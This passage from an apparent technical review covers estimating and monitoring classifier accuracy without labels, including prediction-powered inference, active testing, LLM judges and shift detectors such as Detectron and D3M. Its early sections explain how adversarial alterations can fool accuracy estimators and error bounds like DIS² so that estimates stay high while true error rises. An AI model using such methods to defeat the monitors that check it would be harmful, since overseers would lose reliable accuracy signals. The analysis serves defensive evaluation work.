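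Keeping the second model secret may not be enough. In one version of Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, the attacker could see only the target network's predicted classes and used a group of other ImageNet networks as a substitute. The attack still damaged the target's confidence estimates. Networks trained on the same images may be similar enough that alterations designed against one also work on another, which would be a reason to choose a second model with different training data.

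Using several copies of a network is a poor defense if the attacker knows all of them. Ledda and colleagues attacked ensembles of five networks and found them the least robust of the methods they tested, although ensembles usually give good uncertainty estimates. The attack made the five networks agree almost perfectly, so an estimator that uses disagreement to estimate error would give an estimate near zero.

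### The projection norm on adversarial examples

The projection norm compares network weights, so it can respond to unfamiliar features that do not affect the tested model's confidence. Yu and colleagues tested this in 2022 by altering every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. They converted each method's score into an error rate using a line fitted to ordinary corrupted images.

With the largest alterations, the tested model was wrong on every image. The projection norm predicted an error of 28.1%, and every other method predicted an error below 0%. The projection norm was therefore the only method that predicted any error, but its estimate still implies 72% accuracy when the true accuracy was zero. A user could also mistake 28.1% for a sound estimate, whereas a negative error rate is clearly impossible.

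The attack targeted only the classifier, not the projection norm, so an attacker who knew about the estimator might do more damage. Yu and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attacked dataset may still be easier than detecting a single adversarial example, which is notoriously hard, because the estimator can use patterns across many images.

### Disagreement bounds with up to half the data attacked

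Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, DIS², adds the classifier's source error to a critic's disagreement discrepancy, which is the critic's rate of disagreement with the classifier on target data minus the rate on source data. An attacker who wants to break the bound needs images that the classifier gets wrong but on which the critic agrees with it. Suppose the classifier's error is 8% on both source and unaltered target images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 13% of unaltered target images. Ignoring the sampling term, the bound is 8 + 13 − 3 = 18%. If the attacker alters a quarter of the target images so that the classifier is always wrong on them and the critic always agrees with it, the true target error rises to 31%. The critic's disagreement on target images drops to 9.75%, which lowers the bound to 14.75%.

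Marchant and colleagues ran this kind of attack on eight image datasets in December 2025. They altered 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images, changing each color value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, to push the true error as far above the bound as possible. They compared critics trained with the original DIS² loss, an earlier alternative and their own loss, which they designed to find larger discrepancies.

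Their loss gave the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases when no images were attacked and in all cases when half were. It also produced the fewest violations (cases where the true error exceeded the bound) at every level of attack. But the bounds increasingly underestimated the error as the share of attacked images grew. The table gives results for five of the target datasets, first without an attack and then with half the images attacked.

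| Target data | True error | Bound, original loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 9.3% → 35.7% | 19.4% → 20.2% | 28.7% → 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, frost | 16.9% → 35.7% | 26.5% → 27.0% | 56.7% → 51.9% |
| Satellite images from later years | 47.1% → 71.7% | 74.5% → 69.7% | 95.3% → 92.5% |
| Entity-13, new subpopulations | 46.5% → 69.7% | 48.4% → 44.9% | 44.2% → 47.0% |
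| Living-17, new subpopulations | 69.5% → 83.7% | 84.9% → 75.0% | 77.1% → 80.1% |

When half the images are attacked, the original loss fails on all five datasets and the new loss fails on three, even though the attack in these tests targeted critics trained with the new loss. Each attack ran only once, and Marchant and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from any single dataset.

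The true error rose by 14 to 26 points, but the bounds from the new loss changed by less than 5 points and sometimes fell. The bounds that still held did so because they had already been loose enough to cover the extra errors. On the camera-trap photographs and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the new loss gave a bound of 100% with or without an attack, which always holds but is useless.

The bounds barely responded partly because the critics receive only the classifier's raw class scores as input. If an altered image produces the same scores as an ordinary source image, a critic that disagrees with the classifier on one must also disagree on the other, and its training penalizes disagreement on source images.

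### What a defender can still claim

A classifier's accuracy under attack is separate from the quality of the accuracy estimate. In the example with a quarter of the images altered, accuracy under attack is 69% and ATC's estimate is off by 25 points. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack leaves accuracy unchanged and damages only the confidences. The second model, which the alterations did not affect, gave a good estimate of 71% even though the classifier was still failing. Measuring accuracy under one attack doesn't show how the classifier would perform under a stronger one.

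A certificate is a proof that no alteration up to a given size can change a particular prediction. Suppose hospital B can certify the classifier's predictions on 950 of the 1,000 images it receives. If the attacker's alterations were all within that size, the classifier would have made the same predictions on the original versions of those 950 images. The attack can therefore have changed at most 50 predictions and moved accuracy by at most 5 points. The certificates do not show whether the 950 predictions are right, and they don't protect the confidences that an estimator uses. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that existing certificates for uncertainty do not guarantee that confidence will still separate right answers from wrong ones.

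A defender can also limit how many inputs an attacker controls. If an estimator like ATC scores each image separately and is exact on unaltered images, altering a share s of them can make its estimate wrong by at most s. If 95% of B's images come straight from its own scanners and outsiders handle only the other 5%, an attack on that 5% can add at most 5 percentage points to the estimator's usual error. This argument does not cover the projection norm or DIS², which train a new model on the target data, because a few altered images could affect that model's predictions on all the others.

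Without such limits, a high estimate is not evidence of high accuracy when someone has a reason to manipulate it. Disagreement with an independent model is still a useful warning, but agreement is reassuring only if the attacker could not have fooled both models. Correctly labeling a random sample of the received images would give a direct measure of accuracy, whatever the attacker had done to them, but the result would hold only until the attacker changed tactics.

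## Adding a small labeled sample

Hospital B can measure the classifier's accuracy directly by labeling a random sample of its own images. The share of correct predictions in the sample is an unbiased estimate of target accuracy, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If the true accuracy is a and the sample has n images, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is

√( a(1 − a) / n )

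Suppose B labels 200 images and the classifier is right on 78% of them. The standard error is about 2.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 84%. If B needs 75% accuracy, this sample is too small to tell whether the classifier reaches it. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side would take about 6,600 labels.

A label-free estimator can make this estimate more precise. B can use the labels to measure the estimator's bias on its images and subtract it, rather than assume the bias is zero, as it would have to without labels.

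### Correcting predictions with labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. It needs a prediction g for each image of whether the classifier is right. This can be the classifier's own confidence, or a second model's verdict, with 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". If c is 1 when the classifier really is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

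accuracy = E[c] = E[g] + E[c − g]

B estimates the first term from its large pool of unlabeled images and the second from the labeled sample. Suppose predicted correctness averages 84% on the pool and 85% on the 200 labeled images, but the model classifies only 78% of the labeled images correctly. The predictions are 7 points too high on the labeled images, so B's accuracy estimate for the pool is 84 − 7 = 77%.

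The same calculation can start from the labeled sample. Its predicted correctness is 1 point higher than the pool's, which suggests that the labeled images happen to be slightly easier than average. The method therefore lowers the measured accuracy from 78% to 77%.

The correction also works when the bias is very large. On Kivimäki and colleagues' tutoring data, adding up confidences overestimated accuracy by more than 31 points. Labeling 200 randomly chosen examples would have given an accuracy estimate with a standard error of only 3.5 points, so the gap would have been obvious.

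### How much weight to give the predictions

Inaccurate predictions can make the corrected estimate noisier than the labels alone. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a tuning weight λ:

estimate = labeled accuracy + λ · (average g on the pool − average g on the labeled sample)

With λ = 0 the predictions have no effect, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are random numbers. The pool and the labeled sample come from the same distribution, so the difference in parentheses is zero on average.

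The weight does affect the variance. With n labeled images and N images in the pool, it is

[ Var(c) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(g) − 2λ Cov(c, g) ] / n

This is lowest when λ = Cov(c, g) / ((1 + n/N) Var(g)). If the pool is much larger than the labeled sample, the lowest variance is

(1 − ρ²) Var(c) / n

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true correctness. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by 36% and the standard error falls from 2.9 to 2.3 points. B would need 200/0.64, or about 312, labels to reach the same precision without predictions.

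If g is a second model's yes-or-no verdict, the best weight in this example is 0.68, which gives an estimate of 77.3%. Full weight would give a standard error of 2.5 points. If the verdicts were unrelated to the classifier's correctness, the best weight would be zero, which would leave the standard error at 2.9 points, and full weight would raise it to 3.9.

In practice, B has to estimate the best weight from the same 200 labels. This adds a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

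### What makes a predictor useful

To save labels, prediction-powered inference needs g to separate right predictions from wrong ones, but g can be wrong on average. If a classifier has 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8 on every image, average confidence matches accuracy exactly but saves no labels. If confidence were 7 points too high on every image, average confidence would be wrong by 7 points, but the corrected estimate would not change.

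*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by a fraction ρ². Suppose a calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on half its images and 0.65 on the other half. Its confidence explains only 14% of the variance in correctness (ρ² = 0.14), so using it saves 14% of the labels. More unlabeled images help only up to a point. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, B's 200 labels are as good as 286 with a pool of 1,000 unlabeled images, and as good as 312 with an infinite pool.

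A single weight can also waste useful predictions. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which predictions rise with the true outcome over half the inputs and fall with it over the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so the best single weight is zero. Using predictions only in the half where they rise with the outcome reduces the variance by up to 16%. The estimate remains unbiased because the method applies the same filter to the labeled sample and the pool.

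### Choosing which images to label

Random sampling spends most labels on images the classifier gets right. Active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced, labels images where mistakes are more likely. A simple average would then overestimate the error, so the method gives each label a weight that removes the bias. If image m of M has probability q of being the next choice from a pool of N, its weight is

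1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 )

For a large pool, this is approximately 1/(Nq), so an image with three times the average probability of selection counts a third as much.

Suppose 80% of B's images are easy, with a 5% error rate, and 20% are hard, with a 40% error rate. The overall error rate is then 12%. The table shows the standard error for different ways of choosing 200 images to label.

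| How B chooses the images | Share of labels on hard images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 2.3 points |
| In proportion to the probability of error, then reweighted | 67% | 2.3 points |
| In proportion to its square root, then reweighted | 41% | 2.0 points |
| Stratified, in proportion to each group's size | 20% | 2.1 points |
| Stratified, with the best split | 36% | 1.9 points |

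Kossen and colleagues choose images in proportion to their expected loss, which for accuracy is the probability of error. They report needing far fewer labels in their experiments, but in this example the rule does no better than random sampling. It labels few easy images, so each mistake on an easy image counts 2.4 times and adds noise. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of the expected squared loss, which gives the square-root rule in the table.

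Stratified sampling divides the images into groups, samples each group separately and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the pool. This removes the chance variation in how many hard images the sample contains. The best split of the labels gives more to groups whose results vary more.

Active testing needs a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate where the classifier being tested is likely to be wrong. Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested classifier as its own surrogate, because the two sets of predictions would always match. They make an exception when computing power is scarce and the classifier's uncertainty estimates are reliable. An ensemble or a different type of model is more likely to find mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. A bad surrogate can make the accuracy estimate very noisy, though it does not bias it. *Prediction-Powered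 Active Testing* therefore reserves a small part of the selection probability for random choices. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same bias correction for language models.

Active testing and prediction-powered inference can also be combined. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues apply the selection weights to the part of the loss that the predictions do not explain, and select images where this remainder is likely to be large. For example, if a second model reliably recognizes the classifier's mistakes on blurry images, B can use its labels on other images. The researchers suggest fixing λ at 1 for good predictors and 1/2 for weaker ones. If predicted and true losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 helps when the correlation between the labeled estimate and the correction is above 0.5, and λ = 1/2 helps when it is above 0.25.

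### Accuracy within groups

An overall correction can be wrong for every group. Suppose predicted correctness is 10 points too high for images from B's old scanner and accurate for those from its new one. If B uses the scanners equally often, the overall correction is 5 points, which is too small for the old scanner and too large for the new one.

B could correct each scanner's images separately, but each correction would use fewer labels. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called LACE. It combines several easily obtained signals, such as a model's confidence and scores from other models, and fits their weights separately for each group. For ordered groups, such as difficulty levels, it can also use data from neighboring groups.

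If B labels a fraction π of the images and the signals explain a share R² of the variation in correctness within a group, the theoretical gain in efficiency is

1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

A gain of 2 means B gets the same precision with half the labels. In tests on eight benchmarks, with three models and three labeling budgets, the measured gains ranged from 2.73 to 11.03. By the formula, signals would have to explain at least 63% of the variation to produce the smallest gain and at least 91% to produce the largest.

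### Combining several predictors

A second predictor helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two predictors each correlate at 0.6 with correctness. If they correlate at 0.5 with each other, the best combination explains 48% of the variance in correctness, compared with 36% for either alone. If they correlate at 0.9 with each other, the combination explains only 38%.

Predictors also cost money to run. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) divides one budget between predictions and labels. For each input, the method decides which predictors to run, how to weight their outputs, and with what probability to request a human label. It requests labels more often where the chosen predictors are likely to be wrong, and reweights the labels to avoid bias. It learns these rules from a separate, fully labeled sample, whose cost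 the budget does not include.

One experiment estimated how often AI-written summaries of laboratory results matched the patients' records. The researchers created mismatches by altering 15% or 50% of the entries in some records. They used a language model with 30 billion parameters as the cheap predictor and one with 120 billion as the expensive predictor. On this and three other tasks, the method could produce narrower confidence intervals than methods with one predictor. The benefit depended on the predictors' costs, their error patterns and the labeling budget.

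### Which automatic metrics save the most annotation

Developers of translation systems face a similar problem, because human ratings are expensive and automatic scores are biased. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measure how useful an automatic metric is by the share of human ratings it saves. For each pair of systems, they calculate the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores on every text. They then square the correlation between the two sets of differences and average the result over all pairs. A value of 0.4 means evaluators need about 40% fewer human ratings for the same precision.

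A metric can do well on this measure even if it consistently gives worse translations higher scores, because a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one once human ratings show its direction. The measure also distinguishes metrics more clearly than the one used in recent translation competitions. On an English–German dataset, 412 of 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly under this measure, compared with 306 under the older one.

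Gao and colleagues tested the correction on six translation datasets, with 20 to 200 human-rated texts and 800 unrated ones. With GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, 95% confidence intervals from automatic scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. MetricX, a trained metric, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words and phrases.

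Using different texts for each system, rather than the same texts for both, raised the average variance of the corrected estimates by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With few human ratings, the usual significance test can give false positives too often. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the score differences at random, was more reliable but less likely to detect real differences.

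### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge marks each of a model's answers as right or wrong, and its marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, so no unbiased method using randomly chosen labels and these marks can save more than half the labels, however many unlabeled answers the judge marks.

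For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. Each judge in the table marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly.

| Answers the judge marks as wrong | Labels saved |
|---|---|
| All 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 44% |
| 5 wrong answers and 5 right ones | 20% |
| None | 0% |

The judge that approves everything is 90% accurate but provides no information about which answers are wrong. High agreement with human labels therefore does not by itself show that a judge will greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

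Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. When leading models from 2024 gave yes-or-no marks, savings stayed below half except when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead increased the savings, which slightly exceeded half when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model that was 5% less accurate.

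A more accurate judge can save more labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the tested model, labels can become up to 2/ε times as valuable. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore save up to three quarters of the labels. Such a judge may be realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, but not when the tested model is better than every available judge. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 11 times, which would be impossible under the limit's conditions.

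The proof assumes random sampling, so stratification can help. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments, adding a judge's marks to a stratified sample rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge was no better than the tested model.

### When the labels do not come from the target data

The correction is unbiased only if the labeled sample represents the pool. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists this among the method's core assumptions.

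Suppose B uses hospital A's labeled images instead of labeling its own. With confidence as the predictor and λ = 1, the method gives the same estimate as difference of confidences. That estimate is right only if the classifier is equally overconfident at both hospitals. More labels from A would narrow the confidence interval without moving it closer to B's true accuracy.

Labels from B can also be unrepresentative. Suppose 80% of its images are routine, with a predicted correctness of 88% and a true accuracy of 86%, and 20% are difficult, with a predicted correctness of 68% and a true accuracy of 46%. Across all images, predicted correctness averages 84% and true accuracy is 78%. If pathologists label only the difficult images, the measured bias is 22 points. Subtracting that from 84% gives an estimate of 62%, which is 16 points too low.

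B can deliberately label difficult images more often and correct for this with weights, as in active testing, provided every image has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Zhang and colleagues also describe a way to reweight labeled benchmark questions to match the mix of questions a deployed model receives. Their method again relies on the covariate shift assumption, here that the model's accuracy on each kind of question is the same in both settings.

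A correction estimated for one model can also fail when reused for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its assumptions may hold for one model but not the other. If a judge overestimates one classifier's accuracy by 7 points and another's by 2, subtracting 7 from both underestimates the second's accuracy by 5 points.

The predictor must also be independent of the labeled sample. If B trains it on the same 200 labels, its predictions will fit those images better than they fit the unlabeled ones, and the measured bias will be too small. B can avoid this by dividing the labeled images into parts and making predictions for each part with a model trained on the others.

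A correction can also go out of date. If B replaces its scanner in March, labels from January no longer measure the bias, so alarms that use this method to monitor a deployed model need new labels.

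## Monitoring a deployed model without labels

Once hospital B uses the classifier every day, it needs a rule for when to stop and investigate. A good rule rarely raises an alarm when nothing is wrong (a low false-alarm rate), usually raises one when accuracy has fallen (a high detection rate), and needs few images to do so.

Labels often arrive too late to help with monitoring. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the examples of fraud, which a bank may confirm only after a customer disputes a charge, and loan defaults, which happen months after the lending decision. Engineers therefore watch input statistics, although these correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

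### Harmful and harmless shifts

With enough data, a test for any change in the inputs will detect changes that do not matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should respond only to harmful shifts, which they define as those where

target error > source error + ε

The user chooses the tolerance ε, such as 5 percentage points.

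The same kind of shift can be harmless or harmful. In one simulation, with the two classes renamed as tumors and healthy tissue, 25% of source images show tumors. The best classifier for these data is wrong on 33% of tumors and 6% of healthy images, for an overall error of 12.7%. The error falls to 8.7% if tumors make up 10% of images and rises to 26.0% if they make up 75%. A test for changes in the inputs would raise an alarm in both cases, even though only the second shift is harmful.

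### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called Detectron for batches as small as 10 unlabeled inputs. Like the DIS² error bound, it trains critics to disagree with the classifier on target data:

1. Train a critic to predict the correct labels on source data and to disagree with the classifier on a batch of n target inputs. Each target input counts only 1/(n + 1) as much as a source example, so disagreeing on the whole batch is not worth one extra mistake on source data.
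2. Set aside the inputs on which the critic disagrees and train another critic on the rest. Stop after at most five critics.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one critic disagrees with the classifier.
4. Do the same with 100 batches of n unseen source inputs. This can happen before deployment.
5. Raise an alarm if the target batch's share is higher than 95% of the source batches' shares.

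If the target images resemble the source images in the ways that matter, a critic that fits the source labels can disagree with the classifier on only a few of them. Suppose the critics disagree with the classifier on at most 4 of 20 images in 95 of the 100 source batches, but on 9 of 20 images from B. Detectron then raises an alarm. The 45% disagreement rate on B is not an estimate of the classifier's error, because the critics trained on those same images and would eventually disagree on all of them if training continued. The comparison with the source batches is still fair because they go through the same process.

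A second version of Detectron averages the predictions of the classifier and critics and uses the entropy of that average, a measure of its uncertainty, instead of the disagreement rate. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. The output test compares the classifier's class probabilities on source and target data. This was the most effective approach in Rabanser and colleagues' study of shift detection.

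| Target data | Inputs | Output test | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 10 | 7% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 50 | 12% | 83% | 92% |
| Lymph-node images | 10 | 16% | 97% | 97% |
| Lymph-node images | 50 | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records | 10 | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart-disease records | 50 | 46% | 82% | 100% |

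All three shifts reduce accuracy, so the results do not show how often Detectron raises an alarm for a harmless shift. The 5% rate applies only when there is no shift. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that Detectron is very sensitive to differences between datasets and could prevent a model from being used where it would benefit people.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose B tests a batch every week, a harmful shift is present in 1% of weeks, and the test detects 97% of such shifts. Over 10,000 weeks, the test would raise 97 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

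Marchant and colleagues improved Detectron by training its critics with the loss they had proposed for DIS². Detectron's original loss rewards a critic for spreading its probability evenly over the classes the classifier did not choose. Suppose there are five classes and, for one kind of input, the target data carry 60% of the weight in the training loss and the source data 40%. The critic should disagree with the classifier, but the original loss is lowest when the critic gives the classifier's class a probability of 0.4 and the other four classes 0.15 each, so the critic still agrees. The new loss does not require an even split.

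The two losses are equivalent with only two classes, so Marchant and colleagues used heart-disease records with five levels of severity. They repeated the test 500 times for each batch size and measured the AUC, the chance that a shifted batch scores higher than an unshifted one.

| Patients in the batch | AUC, original loss | AUC, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
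| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

### D3M

Detectron needs the training data and has to train new critics for every batch. Hospitals may not be allowed to keep the training data, and a small device may lack the computing power to train critics. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that avoids both requirements.

1. Train a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the raw class scores instead of a single set of scores. Averaging over this distribution gives the classifier's normal predictions.
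2. Draw a random sample of held-out source inputs. Generate many alternative sets of predictions from the distribution, measure how often each set disagrees with the normal predictions, and keep the highest rate. Repeat this for many samples.
3. After deployment, calculate the highest disagreement rate in the same way for a batch of target inputs. Raise an alarm if it is above, say, 90% of the source rates.

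The alternative predictions come from other models that are plausible given the training data. They vary less than the predictions of separately trained critics would, because only the last layer differs. The developer has to build this layer into the classifier, so a hospital could not simply add D3M to a finished product.

With 10 lymph-node images, D3M detected the shift 89% of the time, close to Detectron's 97%. On heart-disease records, it detected 38% of shifts with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, with a standard deviation between runs of 19 to 33 percentage points. The comparison favors D3M because it allowed D3M a 10% false-alarm rate, whereas the detection rates listed for Detectron and the other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. It also omits the entropy version of Detectron, which did better on the heart-disease records.

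### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) reverses the burden of proof by assuming that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin m until the data give enough evidence against this. Its test returns "suitable" if they do and "inconclusive" otherwise, so a lack of data never counts in the model's favor.

The filter fits a logistic regression on labeled source data to predict the probability that each of the classifier's answers is right. The regression's inputs are 12 signals, such as confidence and the gap between the two highest raw scores. The filter then uses a one-sided t-test to compare the average probability on source and target data.

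Suppose these averages are 90% at hospital A and 87% at hospital B, the standard deviation is 20 points at both, and the margin is 5 points, which puts the limit at 85%. With 1,000 images from each hospital, B's average is 2.2 standard errors above the limit. The 5% significance level requires about 1.65, so the filter returns "suitable". With only 100 images from B, the average is 1.0 standard errors above the limit, so the filter returns "inconclusive".

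The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the predicted probabilities are right on average at both hospitals, or if B knows how far off they are and adjusts the margin:

adjusted margin = m + overestimate on source data − overestimate on target data

If the probabilities are 4 points too high at B and correct at A, the margin shrinks from 5 points to 1. B's average then has to be at least 89%, so the classifier fails, which is correct because its true accuracy is 83%. Measuring the overestimate at B requires labels, and Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labeled sample periodically.

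They tested the filter without this adjustment and with a margin of zero. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. But these experiments reused 46 target datasets and three models, so they provide much less evidence than 29,000 independent experiments would. Confidence-based estimates also work well on satellite images but are much less accurate on the lymph-node images, which the tests did not include.

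### Testing every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for a single use. If B tests a new batch every day and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and 99% after 90 days.

B could divide the 5% among all future tests, with smaller shares for later ones. If test i gets a share proportional to 1/i², the 100th test is allowed a false-alarm rate of only 0.0003%, so it will miss most problems. When each test reuses earlier data, this correction is also stricter than necessary because the tests tend to make the same errors.

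Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all valid at once with a chosen probability. Their test needs labels and works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper bound U on the source error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ_S.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound L_t on the average error since deployment. With probability at least 1 − δ_T, none of these bounds is ever too high.
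3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

If no harmful shift occurs, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however often B checks. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including gradual drift, even when labels arrive late. When the researchers applied this test to handwritten digits, only sliding the digits sideways was consistently harmful, though people would probably find it the least disruptive of the changes tested.

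The average error since deployment responds slowly to a sudden change. Suppose U is 12.5% and ε is 5 points, so the alarm requires a lower bound above 17.5%. If the error is 10% for the first 1,000 labeled images and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 600 labeled images to reach 17.5%, and the lower bound takes longer still. Starting a separate test at every time point solves this problem, but then false alarms will eventually occur. If each test's false-alarm probability is at most δ, the first false alarm comes after at least 1/δ observations on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its own design detects larger increases in error sooner, on average.

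Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to unlabeled data in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input, flag inputs with high predicted errors, and track the flagged share over time. This can work even when the second model is quite inaccurate. In tests on tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but usually at least three quarters of the inputs it flagged after deployment did have high errors.

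The limit on false alarms now depends on the assumption that the share of inputs flagged despite low errors does not rise above its source level. A new scanner that makes images look difficult without causing mistakes would violate this assumption. Even if it holds, the monitor may still miss harmful shifts, because the second model may fail to flag new kinds of mistakes.

### Adding a few labels

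*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few labels with many unlabeled inputs. At each step, the method estimates the error with prediction-powered inference, then applies the same kind of sequential test as Podkopaev and Ramdas. It chooses the weight on the predictions using only data from earlier steps, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The limit on false alarms therefore holds even if the predictions are inaccurate.

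In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images and gave the monitor one labeled and 15 unlabeled images per step. The average error passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the labels-only version at about step 800. A monitor that used only unlabeled data did not raise one.

The unlabeled images thus cut the delay from about 200 steps to 160. Better predictions shorten the delay more. For a question-answering model, the average time to an alarm was 509 steps with the weakest predictor and 450 with the strongest. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make the delays longer.

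### Monitoring in hospitals

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on past hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018 and tested it on each half-year afterward. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M seldom raised an alarm, less often than several other methods. In a second test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients of other ages to the target data. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives. Because these tests cover both a nearly harmless shift and a harmful one, they are better evidence than benchmarks where every shift is harmful. However, the true outcomes for this task are known within two weeks, so a label-free alarm saves at most two weeks.

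Other outcomes never become known. If a model predicts that a patient will need hospital care and a nurse's visit prevents it, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider that uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring of the model's inputs detected a shift in patients' latest values for lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test. Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the shifted values to see how its predictions changed. A test for input changes does not measure accuracy, but it can identify the variable that someone should check.

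Hospitals that buy a model usually cannot get its training data, so they cannot use Detectron in its original form. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) simulates this situation with the lymph-node images by taking its reference data from three hospitals where the model is already in use. The model must perform as expected on the reference data, and a hospital needs some labels to confirm that. Without this check, the hospital may treat a model that was failing from the start as normal.

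### Failures that cause no alarm

A monitor misses the same failures as the estimator it uses. On Kivimäki and colleagues' tutoring data, accuracy fell by more than 35 points, but the accuracy estimated by summing the model's confidences would have fallen by only about 4, so an alarm set for a 5-point drop would not have gone off.

The earlier example of a classifier that relies only on color shows how the designs differ. Its confidence is the same at both hospitals, so the suitability filter would approve it, given enough images. D3M would also miss the failure if the network's features contain only color. Detectron, like DIS², could detect it if its critics learn to use the shape of the cell nuclei. None of the three methods can detect a change in how hospital B's pathologists label borderline growths. Ginsberg and colleagues warn against trusting such systems blindly.

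The usual way to monitor a deployed model is to label a random sample of its inputs at regular intervals. Suppose a classifier's accuracy was 90% at deployment, and each quarter the operator labels 200 images and investigates if fewer than 86.5% of the predictions are right. If accuracy hasn't changed, about 5% of audits will raise a false alarm. An audit would detect a fall to 80% accuracy about 99% of the time, but a fall to 87% only about 40% of the time. A sudden failure could also continue for up to three months before the next audit.

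Label-free alarms can shorten that wait by prompting an extra audit. B should still audit on schedule when there are no alarms, because otherwise it would never check for failures that its monitor cannot detect.

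## Language models on new tasks and prompts

Suppose hospital B wants a language model to read its pathology reports and give the stage of each tumor. The reports are again unlabeled, but most of the methods for classifiers can't be applied directly.

B doesn't know which texts the developer trained the model on, so it has no source data for calculating weights or fitting a threshold. B can use labeled data from other tasks instead, but those tasks may have little in common with B's reports.

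The answers are free text, which makes confidence harder to define. If the model gives "stage II" a probability of 0.45 and "stage 2" a probability of 0.40, its highest probability is 0.45, although the two answers mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.85. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. If every word has a probability of 0.95, a 20-word answer has a total probability of 0.36, while a two-word answer has 0.90.

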